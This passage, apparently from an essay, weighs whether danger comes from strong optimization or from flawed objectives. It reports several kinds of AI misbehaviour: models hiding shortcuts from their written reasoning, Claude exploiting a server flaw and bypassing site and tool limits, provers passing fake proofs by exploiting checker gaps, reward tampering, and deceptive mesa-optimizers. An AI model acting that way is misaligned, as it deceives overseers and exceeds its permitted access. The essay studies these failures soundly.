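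Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of data limits useful selection. In their mathematical model, the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. Those comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nobody has learned anything about the rest, so choosing one of them is worth no more than average. At best, the system finds the top answer among the 2M, and the highest of that many normal draws can't be expected to exceed the average by much more than σ√(2 log 2M). A limit of K on the KL divergence caps the gain separately at σ√(2K). Together,

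gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular question. Once K passes the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the limit. Doubling M raises that point by about one bit, the same exchange rate as when the factory company checks plans at random to establish its average error.

More data raises the limit on the gain only slowly. With p = 1, the most favorable case, the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so the company would need 500 times as much data to raise it by 37%.

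Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57%.

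A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxies don't determine the exact formula, though the square root fit better for the larger ones. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, the fits fell to around 95% or 96%. Plain log M then fit slightly better for the smallest proxies, but the diminishing returns are clear in every version.

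In the mathematical model, selecting beyond the limit does no harm. The proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so an answer the data provide no information about gets an average score and isn't favored. Gao's falling curves require a proxy that gives unfamiliar answers high scores without good grounds. If the proxy accounted for its uncertainty, the extra selection would be wasted, but the system would keep its earlier gains.

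### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, attribute the damage from overoptimization to mistakes about the best answers. In their analysis, the quality of an answer is the share of the starting model's answers that it beats, so an answer with a quality of 0.9 beats 90% of them. The score has the same spread as quality but may put some answers in the wrong order. A KL penalty of strength β again weights each answer by exp(u/β), where u is the score. If v(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u, the average quality of the policy's answers is

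∫ v(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As β shrinks, the exponential puts nearly all the weight on high scores. The next table applies this formula to three scores at the same levels of divergence.

| Score | Quality at 0.9 bits | Quality at 1.9 bits | Quality at 5.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Ranks the worst half in reverse | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
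| Ranks the best half in reverse | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Both flawed scores misplace half of the answers. Selection works almost perfectly with one but ends up choosing middling answers with the other.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score only has to rank the best answers correctly. This holds in the table because the score misranks bad answers only against other bad answers. The formula weights errors by how high an answer scores, whatever its true quality, so a terrible answer with a score near 1 would do as much damage as any mistake about excellent ones. That is why perfecting the score for excellent plans backfired in one of Kwa's examples.

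To improve scores where it matters, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. They asked GPT-4.1 to write a rubric for each question, compare two strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. For a question about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until the rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 health questions, using different versions of the rubrics, and compared its answers with those of a stronger model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained won 10.8% of comparisons before training and 21.7% after training with the original rubrics. Its win rate was 22.4% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of great answers, and 34.4% with four pairs of great answers from a variety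 of models.

With longer training, models trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined only once, peaked early and then got worse quickly. Models trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains much longer but eventually declined too. The curves were similar in finance.

The explanation in terms of top answers roughly fits these results. The best-performing rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% for the original rubrics, with ties counted as mistakes. But rubrics refined with four pairs of answers from a single model had slightly higher agreement, at 49.2%, and produced a worse model. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. That doesn't explain all of the improvement, because scores on a health benchmark with criteria from experts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

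### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. If that held generally, developers could use an accuracy test to decide how hard to optimize. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that such a test can be misleading.

One experiment used language models to judge creative writing. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories, and smaller judges learned to copy its verdicts. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, while others gave only a verdict. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often about stories written by people.

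Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a language model to write stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate, verdict-only judge produced the better writer according to the gold judge. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the verdict-only judge's writer peaked at 961 on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. The reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 of a writer trained by a reasoning judge that had never learned the gold judge's preferences. Learning those preferences had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%, but after enough optimization the more accurate judge no longer produced the better writer.

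The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge, like the non-reasoning judges, gave only verdicts, so it might share their blind spots. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. But Raychev and colleagues also compared earlier and later versions of the same reasoning judge, and some earlier, less accurate versions trained better writers.

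A defender of the proxy view can accept all of this, because the judge's 83% accuracy is for stories that people wrote. The writer soon produces stories of another kind, and the result depends on how accurately the judge rates those. This is a harder problem for anyone who hopes to choose a safe amount of selection in advance, because the judge can't be tested on those stories until the optimization has produced them.

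### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

In the experiments on answers and stories, optimization made the work worse, but it can also make the work harder to check. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what can happen when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The passage is about shortcuts, or ways to get a good score without properly doing the task.

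Google analyzed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left out of the written reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the total had grown.

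Mentions of shortcuts fell in the run that put pressure on the model's reasoning, but stayed about the same in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. A model under that pressure can improve its score by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning while still using it.

On the proxy view, this is clearly a case of a wrong objective, since a score that responds to what a model writes about shortcuts doesn't measure how many it takes. Someone more worried about the strength of optimization can point out that it damaged the evidence people would have used to notice the problem. A company that plans to keep optimizing until it sees trouble needs evidence that the optimization doesn't alter.

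### When the task counts and the means don't

In controlled experiments of this kind, the system can't act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which the company's model, Claude, did so while carrying out tasks. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

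Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier that year. Some press coverage was harsher. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) described the model as meddling with those sites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

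On the proxy view, the likely explanation is an incomplete objective. If an evaluation rewards finding a piece of information and doesn't penalize ignoring restrictions, the highest score goes to a system that ignores them whenever this helps. The remedy would be to score the means as well. Anthropic's account of the earlier incidents fits this explanation, because the models pursued the assigned goal in unacceptable ways. Anthropic called their actions misaligned but said that they never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to end the task.

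Someone who thinks strong optimization is dangerous in itself would cite the same fact. Soares's argument about strong plans implies that a system good at getting around obstacles will also get around a payment page or an access rule. The model did not need a bad goal to treat the rule as part of the problem to solve, and developers would have to anticipate every such rule to include it in the score.

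These cases don't show which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic was reporting what had happened, and nobody ran the same tasks with a more complete score or with a weaker system. An experiment would have to vary both the score and the system's capability to show whether violations become rarer when the score counts them and whether they return as the system gets more capable.

### Where the views predict different results

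The results of experiments that vary both the strength of optimization and the quality of the objective are evidence against the claim that strength alone causes the damage. At the same amount of optimization, larger reward models, more comparisons and better rubrics all improved results, and larger reward models and better rubrics also delayed the decline. The evidence fits much better with a more careful claim, that a strong search will probably reach places where its objective is wrong. This claim predicts that results will peak and then decline under any score people could realistically build, and they eventually did so even with the best rubrics.

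The experiments with a gold model could not have refuted the proxy view. They define V as the gold model's score, so optimizing that score directly could not have made V worse. A real test would be to optimize the gold score as hard as possible and then ask people whether they like the results. They might not, since the gold model in Gao's experiment scored a pothole above a sponge as the answer to a riddle.

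The results best support the middle view, but they also make it harder to apply, because Raychev's judges show that a low error rate on ordinary options may be a poor predictor of the error rate on the options that optimization will produce.

All of this evidence comes from modest amounts of optimization. Picking the best of 60,000 answers applies about 16 bits of selection, while Bensinger's argument concerns plans for feats that no person has managed. Money, computers and control over readers are also of no use in writing a short answer or a story, so these experiments would not reveal steps that gain power even if such steps were common in stronger searches. Claude did act in the open world, but on tasks that people can do themselves. Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advised caution about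 extrapolating that far.

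## Whether an objective can stay accurate under strong search

All of those experiments treat the accuracy of the objective and the strength of the search as independent. Gao's caution about models that deliberately manipulate a proxy gives a reason to question that assumption. If a strong enough search can find or create errors in any score, accuracy depends on strength. In that case, all harm could come from errors in the objective, as the proxy view holds, and still nobody would know how to build a strong optimizer that is safe.

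Machine-checked mathematics is the best place to look for an objective that stays accurate, because a computer can determine whether a proof is valid.

### Yudkowsky's safe theorem prover

In the 2021 debate, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his picture of intelligence ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought it didn't, and he imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He suggested that people could then try to build a "shallow mind" that memorizes a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and searches very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work.

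Ngo had a more capable system in mind, one that understands mathematics better than people do but has no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky was more doubtful about such a system. People prove theorems with the same brains their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another, so he expected a deep talent for mathematics to bring other talents with it, though he thought this would probably happen more slowly with theorem proving than with other work.

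Science worried Yudkowsky more. Ngo guessed this was because people have to read and judge scientific results, while a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments in it.

He objected to the theorem prover mainly because it wouldn't help enough. He believed that whoever first built very capable AI would have between three months and two years to stop others from building a version that destroys the world. He knew of no theorem whose proof would achieve that. He said that if someone found one, he would drop everything else for it.

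### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language so precise that a small program called the kernel can check every step.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct on four grounds. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming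 languages had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported most of these results within hours of the announcement. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes to check a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked the 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

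The amount of selection behind such a proof depends on the base distribution, but it is large under any reasonable choice. A shortened version of about 76,000 lines followed on November 25. If a skilled Lean writer had a 99% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 76,000 right would be about one in 2¹¹⁰⁰. Finding a valid proof of that length would then take about 1,100 bits of selection. In Gao's experiments, the proxy and the gold score diverged well before 16 bits. As far as anyone can tell, Lean's acceptance of the file still matched whether it proved the Riemann hypothesis at more than 1,000 bits.

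### A safe output from a general system

The proof refutes the claim that rarity alone makes an output dangerous, since it is one of the rarest texts anyone has ever looked for and reading it harms nobody. It is much weaker evidence against Bensinger's argument about randomly drawn plans, because that argument concerns feats that take resources and that other people could obstruct. Seizing a power plant doesn't make a proof more valid, but it could help a system that is still looking for one, since more electricity means more computing. Any pressure to gain power would act on the system doing the search, and Lean checks only the proofs that system submits.

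Claude, the searcher in this case, is a general-purpose model, unlike Yudkowsky's shallow mind or Ngo's pure mathematician. The same model got around access rules on real websites in the incidents Anthropic reported. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), credits Claude with writing con-leche, under heavy human supervision. Con-leche is one of the checkers that later accepted the Riemann proof. The episode can't settle whether a machine that only does mathematics would be safe, because nobody built one. It does establish that people can get a correct and harmless answer from a very strong search without first showing that the system behind it is harmless.

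Even in mathematics, people want more from a proof than validity. Many mathematicians care about a proof mainly for its ideas, and 17 million lines of code are nearly useless for learning them. Rubinstein used AI tools to write a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but the guide still relies on the Lean code to prove them. Lean would also accept a valid proof that some widely used cipher is easy to break, whatever harm that proof might cause. Lean is accurate in only one sense, because it checks validity almost perfectly but doesn't measure the other things people care about.

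### Proving the wrong statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

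That slip makes the statement false, so it has no valid proof. Other slips make a statement easier to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers. Some formal versions left out half the question. In one case the assumptions contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed from them. Lean's conventions also cause trouble, because 2 − 3 in the natural numbers and 2 ÷ 0 both equal 0. Across about 10,000 problems, many of them variants of one another, automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings and confirmed about 400 definite faults.

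A prover's successes are a biased sample of these mistakes, since it can solve the problems that a mistake made trivial but not the ones that a mistake made false. Suppose that out of 1,000 hard problems, ten are accidentally trivial and ten are accidentally false. A weak prover that solves 1% of the sound problems gets about ten of those plus the ten trivial ones, so half of its successes are spurious. A strong prover that solves 90% of the sound problems gets 882 of them plus the same ten trivial ones, so only about 1% of its successes are spurious. In this example, more capability makes a success more trustworthy. But on problems that are too hard even for the strong prover, most of its successes are again accidentally trivial problems.

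Checking the statement gets harder as mathematics gets more advanced. The Xena post describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills many journal articles. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. A proof is good evidence that no mistake in the definitions made the theorem false, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that made the theorem weaker. This problem didn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in a library that people had checked.

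The same approach can reach beyond pure mathematics. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specification and a description of how the processor behaves. Nearly all of the risk of a flawed objective is therefore in 0.4% of the text. But the proofs cover only what those 26,000 lines describe, which doesn't include threats such as a thief reading messages over the owner's shoulder.

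### Gaps in the checker

A correct theorem statement doesn't help if a system can get a bad proof past the checker. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) that this happened while they were training a prover for the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th training step, the share of problems the system appeared to solve jumped, because it had learned to change the text around a theorem so that an empty or bogus proof would pass. The checker confirmed that each file compiled and still contained the target theorem, but it didn't restrict changes to the rest of the file.

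The team wrote a stricter checker and resumed training from step 80. They then used the same 1,024 problems to test a version trained with the old checker and one trained with the new.

| Share of proofs that pass | Trained with the old checker | Trained with the new checker |
|---|---|---|
| Old checker | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| New checker | 27.9% | 48.7% |

After the repair, the system did much worse according to the old checker but solved far more problems according to the new one. About 71% of the proofs that the old checker accepted from the first version were fake. The two versions had trained for a similar number of steps, so the strength of the search was nearly the same, and most of the difference is due to the objective. The new checker may also have gaps that longer training might expose.

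In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best, on 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, some problems call for a function that is never negative, but a computer can test only a limited number of points. A checker that tests only whole numbers will pass cos(2πx), which equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them. A search that is rewarded for passing such a check will find functions that fit the grid this way, even though a random function seldom would.

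Because of a flaw in Lean itself, a command that looks for useful theorems could report success even though the kernel had never checked the result. At least three invalid proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

The kernel has also had flaws. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about halving and tripling whole numbers. It passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The faulty step was in a place the kernel never inspected, and it was written in a form the old nanoda accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

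People usually add a second checker assuming it will make different errors from the first. If each checker passes one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one bad proof in a million will pass both. This protects against honest mistakes. But a search for proofs that pass both checkers will move toward those rare bad proofs, so the protection depends on whether any exist and whether the search can find them.

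Joachim Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, thinks the danger from AI provers is still theoretical. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. The DeepSeek proofs seem to contradict him but may not, because training rewards whatever passes, so a prover can pick up a trick without planning to cheat. Whether the prover meant to cheat makes no difference to the accuracy of the score.

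Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, but a bug in the compiler that built Con-leche could still make the program go wrong. De Moura reports that Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into a second programming language and prove that the translation follows the same method, since two compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. Each repair leaves fewer ways for an error to go undetected. This is the best evidence that an objective can stay accurate under strong search, but it depends on having an exact definition of a correct proof, and no one has a comparable definition of a good factory.

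### Searching for whatever fools the judge

Where no exact definition exists, developers have to rely on a judge, which may be a person, a committee or a trained model. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong illustrated the danger of this by imagining people who choose a future by inspecting detailed simulated worlds and picking the one that looks best. A siren world is built by a hostile designer to look wonderful on inspection while hiding something terrible. A marketing world can be chosen even without a hostile designer, because everything in it goes into what the inspectors look at, at the expense of what they don't. Armstrong recommended limiting the search and settling for a world that is good enough.

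The judge's average error rate gives little protection against strong search. Suppose a reviewer approves a disastrous factory plan only if it has all of 30 superficially reassuring features, such as a certain kind of diagram, and each feature appears independently in half of the engineers' plans. Only about one plan in a billion has all 30, so someone who samples plans at random will almost never find one. But a search that adds one feature at a time and keeps whatever raises the reviewer's rating needs only about 30 trials. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, which picks at random from the top-rated 1% of the engineers' plans, would still choose such a plan at most about once in ten million decisions.

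This is the proxy view applied to a judge, since siren worlds would rank last if the inspectors could see everything in them. But a capable search finds what sways the judge and constructs it, rather than just happening upon the judge's errors. Improving the judge makes it harder to fool, but nobody knows whether fooling it ever becomes too hard for a search that keeps getting stronger.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner instead blames designs in which one part of a system looks for plans and another part grades them. Such a system aims for a high grade, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and the designers have to make the grader withstand every plan the rest of the system can find. Turner compares two children. One wants his mother to judge his plans favorably, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. Only the first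 has a reason to trick his mother into approving a plan. The second would count the trick as a failure, since it wouldn't help him do what he cares about.

Turner's conclusion allows for strong optimization, so it does not support the strength view. It also differs from the usual advice on the proxy view, which is to improve the score. Turner argues that developers should instead stop making a score the system's goal.

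One objection is that the second child also has to choose among plans, and his judgment can be mistaken. A bad plan might strike him as hard work when it isn't. If he went through every possible plan and took the one that seemed best, he'd end up with one that seemed best only because of his mistakes. Turner answers that nobody with sensible values plans this way. People think of a few options, partly by using what they care about to decide what to think about next, and they avoid lines of thought that they expect to mislead them. A chess master finds excellent moves while considering only a handful. If AI systems can work this way, their ability comes mostly from proposing good plans, and very little of it from searching hard for the highest-rated one, where errors in judgment do the most damage. The idea is attractive, but nobody has shown how to train a system to have the second child's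 values and confirm that it has them.

### Acting on the reward

Even a perfect measure of how well the world is going may not be enough to keep a system's objective accurate. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a magic box that shows exactly how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to a learning system as its reward. The system has to work out what determines its reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box, or it could be whatever number the camera sees.

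The system can find out whether its reward depends on the camera or the box by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and normally earns 0.6 a step. If reward depends on the camera, the card earns 1 a step, for a total of 1,000 instead of 600. If it depends on the box, the test loses at most one step's reward. The test is therefore worthwhile if the system assigns the camera explanation a probability above about 0.15%. With only two steps left, that probability must exceed 43%, so a system that optimizes only for near-term reward has much less reason to experiment.

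Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced system would probably run such a test, take over the source of its reward, and then keep using resources to stop anyone from taking it back. Their argument assumes that the system plans rationally under uncertainty, that it gives up little by running the test, and that some way of seizing the reward exists. The most disputable assumption is that the system has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation of its reward that its designers intended.

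This argument comes closest to showing that stronger optimization makes an objective less accurate. The camera is a proxy for the box, so the harm still comes from an error in the objective. But the error has no effect while the system is too weak to reach the camera and cover the lens, because the two numbers match on every option it has. A more capable system has more options, including some on which the numbers differ, even though the score is the same. The score therefore has to be accurate on more options as capability grows, and developers who tested it on a weak system would find no errors.

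In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes the assumption that the learner will seek reward. He points out that reward in training strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which needn't produce a system that seeks reward. A system that never tries the card is never rewarded for using it. This weakens the claim that tampering is nearly inevitable, but it doesn't help once a system stumbles on the trick. Meituan's prover only had to try a few fake proofs for training to reinforce them until they became common, whether or not it was seeking high scores.

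Designers can also prevent a system from tampering with how it is scored. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an inert export of the Riemann proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with the checkers. This isolation is easy when the output is text that does nothing until someone uses it, but much harder when the system runs a factory, because its actions can affect the sensors that monitor the river.

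### Finding a system with aims of its own

Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a different problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches over possible programs and keeps the ones that score well. One of those programs may itself be an optimizer, which searches through options using an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer. The standard comparison is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people, who pursue many other goals and use contraception.

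In that case the program may pursue a different objective from the one its developers wrote down, even if the written one is perfect. Suppose the factory software trains only on sites where the cheapest plans are also the cleanest. A program that pursues clean rivers and one that pursues low costs will then choose the same plans, so even accurate scores won't distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a program that understands it is in training. If it pursues a different objective, it has a reason to behave as its developers wish until they can no longer change it.

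More selection on the same score can't distinguish between programs that all score perfectly. If 100 programs get a perfect score and only one has the goal the developers intended, picking one of them at random gives a wrong program 99 times out of 100, no matter how many lower-scoring programs the search rejected. The actual odds depend on which kinds of program the training method tends to find, and no one has a reliable estimate of that.

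Strength also matters at an earlier stage, because pushing harder for ability in training makes it more likely that the resulting program is itself an optimizer. A weak search on simple tasks may find only a list of rules with no goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied and difficult tasks favor programs that search, because one general method for finding good plans is shorter than a separate rule for every situation and works better in new ones. This is a reason to worry about strong training even under a well-written objective, and it gives some support to the view that strong optimization is dangerous in itself.

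A defender of the proxy view can still describe the failure in terms of a proxy. The options are programs, V is how a program will behave over its whole working life, and U is how it behaved in training, which is an imperfect guide to V. This description is correct, but it makes the proxy view much more demanding. An accurate objective would have to cover everything a program might later do, in situations that don't exist yet, and writing down the right goal for the task would fall far short of that. Developers would also need evidence from inside the program, or training situations varied enough to separate the aims they want from those that only look the same.

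Checking every output avoids part of this problem. A prover with hidden aims might hold back a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless it finds a gap in the checker, so mathematicians can use its proofs without trusting it. The factory company can't check its software's blueprints this way, because no program can confirm from a blueprint that the river will stay clean for decades. The company has to trust either the software's aims or a reviewer whom the software could learn to fool.

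## What the case against mild optimization assumes

Mild optimization would let the company rely less on either one. A quantilizer's limit on harm holds whatever score it uses, so fooling the reviewer can't remove the limit, provided the software draws at random from the top of the engineers' range. The usual objection is that a system mild enough to be safe can't do anything important. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and says that a sponge would do for anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous.

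### The argument in steps

A factory is too modest a goal for this objection, so suppose that a laboratory wants a cure for most cancers. The base distribution is now the spread of research plans that trusted scientists would write. The case against quantilizing goes like this:

1. Outcomes that would transform the world are very rare under any base distribution that people trust.
2. A quantilizer makes an outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.
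3. To have a good chance of a transformative outcome, it therefore needs a q about as small as that outcome's base probability.
4. With a q that small, the limit on harm is so high that it rules nothing out.
5. So a quantilizer is either too weak to matter or not shown to be safe.

Arbital raises the middle part of this argument, noting that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer seems bound to fall short of them. Jermyn goes further in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, concluding that a more powerful quantilizer is also more dangerous. This adds a sixth step, from "not shown to be safe" to "dangerous", which critics often take without comment.

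Suppose that one in a trillion of the scientists' plans would produce the cure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a 10⁻¹²/0.01 chance of picking such a plan, or one in ten billion. For an even chance, q can be at most 2 × 10⁻¹², and for near certainty it has to be about 10⁻¹², which is about 40 bits of selection.

Now suppose that one in a billion of the scientists' plans would cause a disaster, such as the release of a lethal virus. At q = 10⁻¹², the upper bound on the probability of disaster is 10⁻⁹/10⁻¹² = 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If only one plan in 10¹⁵ would cause a disaster, the same q gives a bound of 10⁻¹⁵/10⁻¹², or one in a thousand, so the laboratory is likely to get a cure and has a useful guarantee against disaster.

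So the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Let s be the base probability of success, h the base probability of disaster, and t the chance of success that the laboratory wants. It needs a q of at most s/t, so the bound on disaster can't be lower than

h/q = t × (h/s)

The guarantee no longer depends on q, only on the ratio of harm to success in the base distribution. Even if success is very rare, the guarantee is informative as long as disasters are rarer.

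How low the ratio has to be depends on how much risk people will accept. Yudkowsky's standard is surprisingly loose. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carries out some pivotal engineering task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a quantilizer would pass if the trusted scientists caused disasters a little less than half as often as they found cures.

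Even so, the ratio is plausibly unfavorable for the hardest tasks, since a disaster may take one mistake while a cure may take a long series of discoveries. The laboratory would also struggle to show that the ratio is low. It would have to examine about three quadrillion plans without finding a disaster to establish, by sampling alone, that fewer than one plan in 10¹⁵ is disastrous, and a learned model of the scientists would add further errors. A critic can fairly say that nobody will have such a guarantee in practice. This supports the fifth step, but only as a claim about what people can know.

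### From "no guarantee" to "dangerous"

The limit on reach follows from arithmetic and applies to cures and viruses alike, so it doesn't depend on a view about where danger comes from. The sixth step does require such a view, because an empty bound is compatible with almost any level of risk.

If q equals s and the successful plans have the highest scores, the quantilizer picks a successful plan at random, so the risk is the share of successful plans that are disastrous. With h = 10⁻⁹ and s = 10⁻¹², that share could be anything from zero to one, and the bound is 1,000 regardless. The risk is one in a billion if disasters are no more common among successful plans than among the rest, but disaster is certain if every plan that produces a cure also releases the virus.

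Thomas Kwa's toy model in *The murderous shortcut* (2024) shows how a small change in a task can turn the first situation into the second. A machine has to build a Lego tower by placing a brick at every step while a human operator is present. At each step it acts at random, placing a normal brick a quarter of the time, placing a wobbly brick a quarter of the time, and doing nothing almost half of the time. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Kwa then assumes that training makes the machine certain to finish the tower. He models this by keeping only the random runs that succeed, much as a quantilizer would.

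In one version of the game, either kind of brick works. In the other, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick, unless the machine has already killed him. The table shows the results of both versions for a tower of 75 bricks.

| | Wobbly bricks are fine | Wobbly bricks fail while the operator lives |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of finishing | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻⁴² |
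| Base probability of killing the operator | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Quantilizer's bound on killing | 28,000 | 7 × 10²³ |
| Actual probability of killing, given a finished tower | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 99.9% |

Both bounds are uninformative, but one machine is extremely safe and the other is almost certain to kill. With the second machine, killing the operator doubles the chance of placing an acceptable brick at every later step. Over 74 steps, this advantage grows to a factor of about 2 × 10²², which outweighs the tiny initial probability of pressing the button. Lowering that probability helps only up to a certain number of steps. Kwa calculates that a 1,000-step tower would require a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

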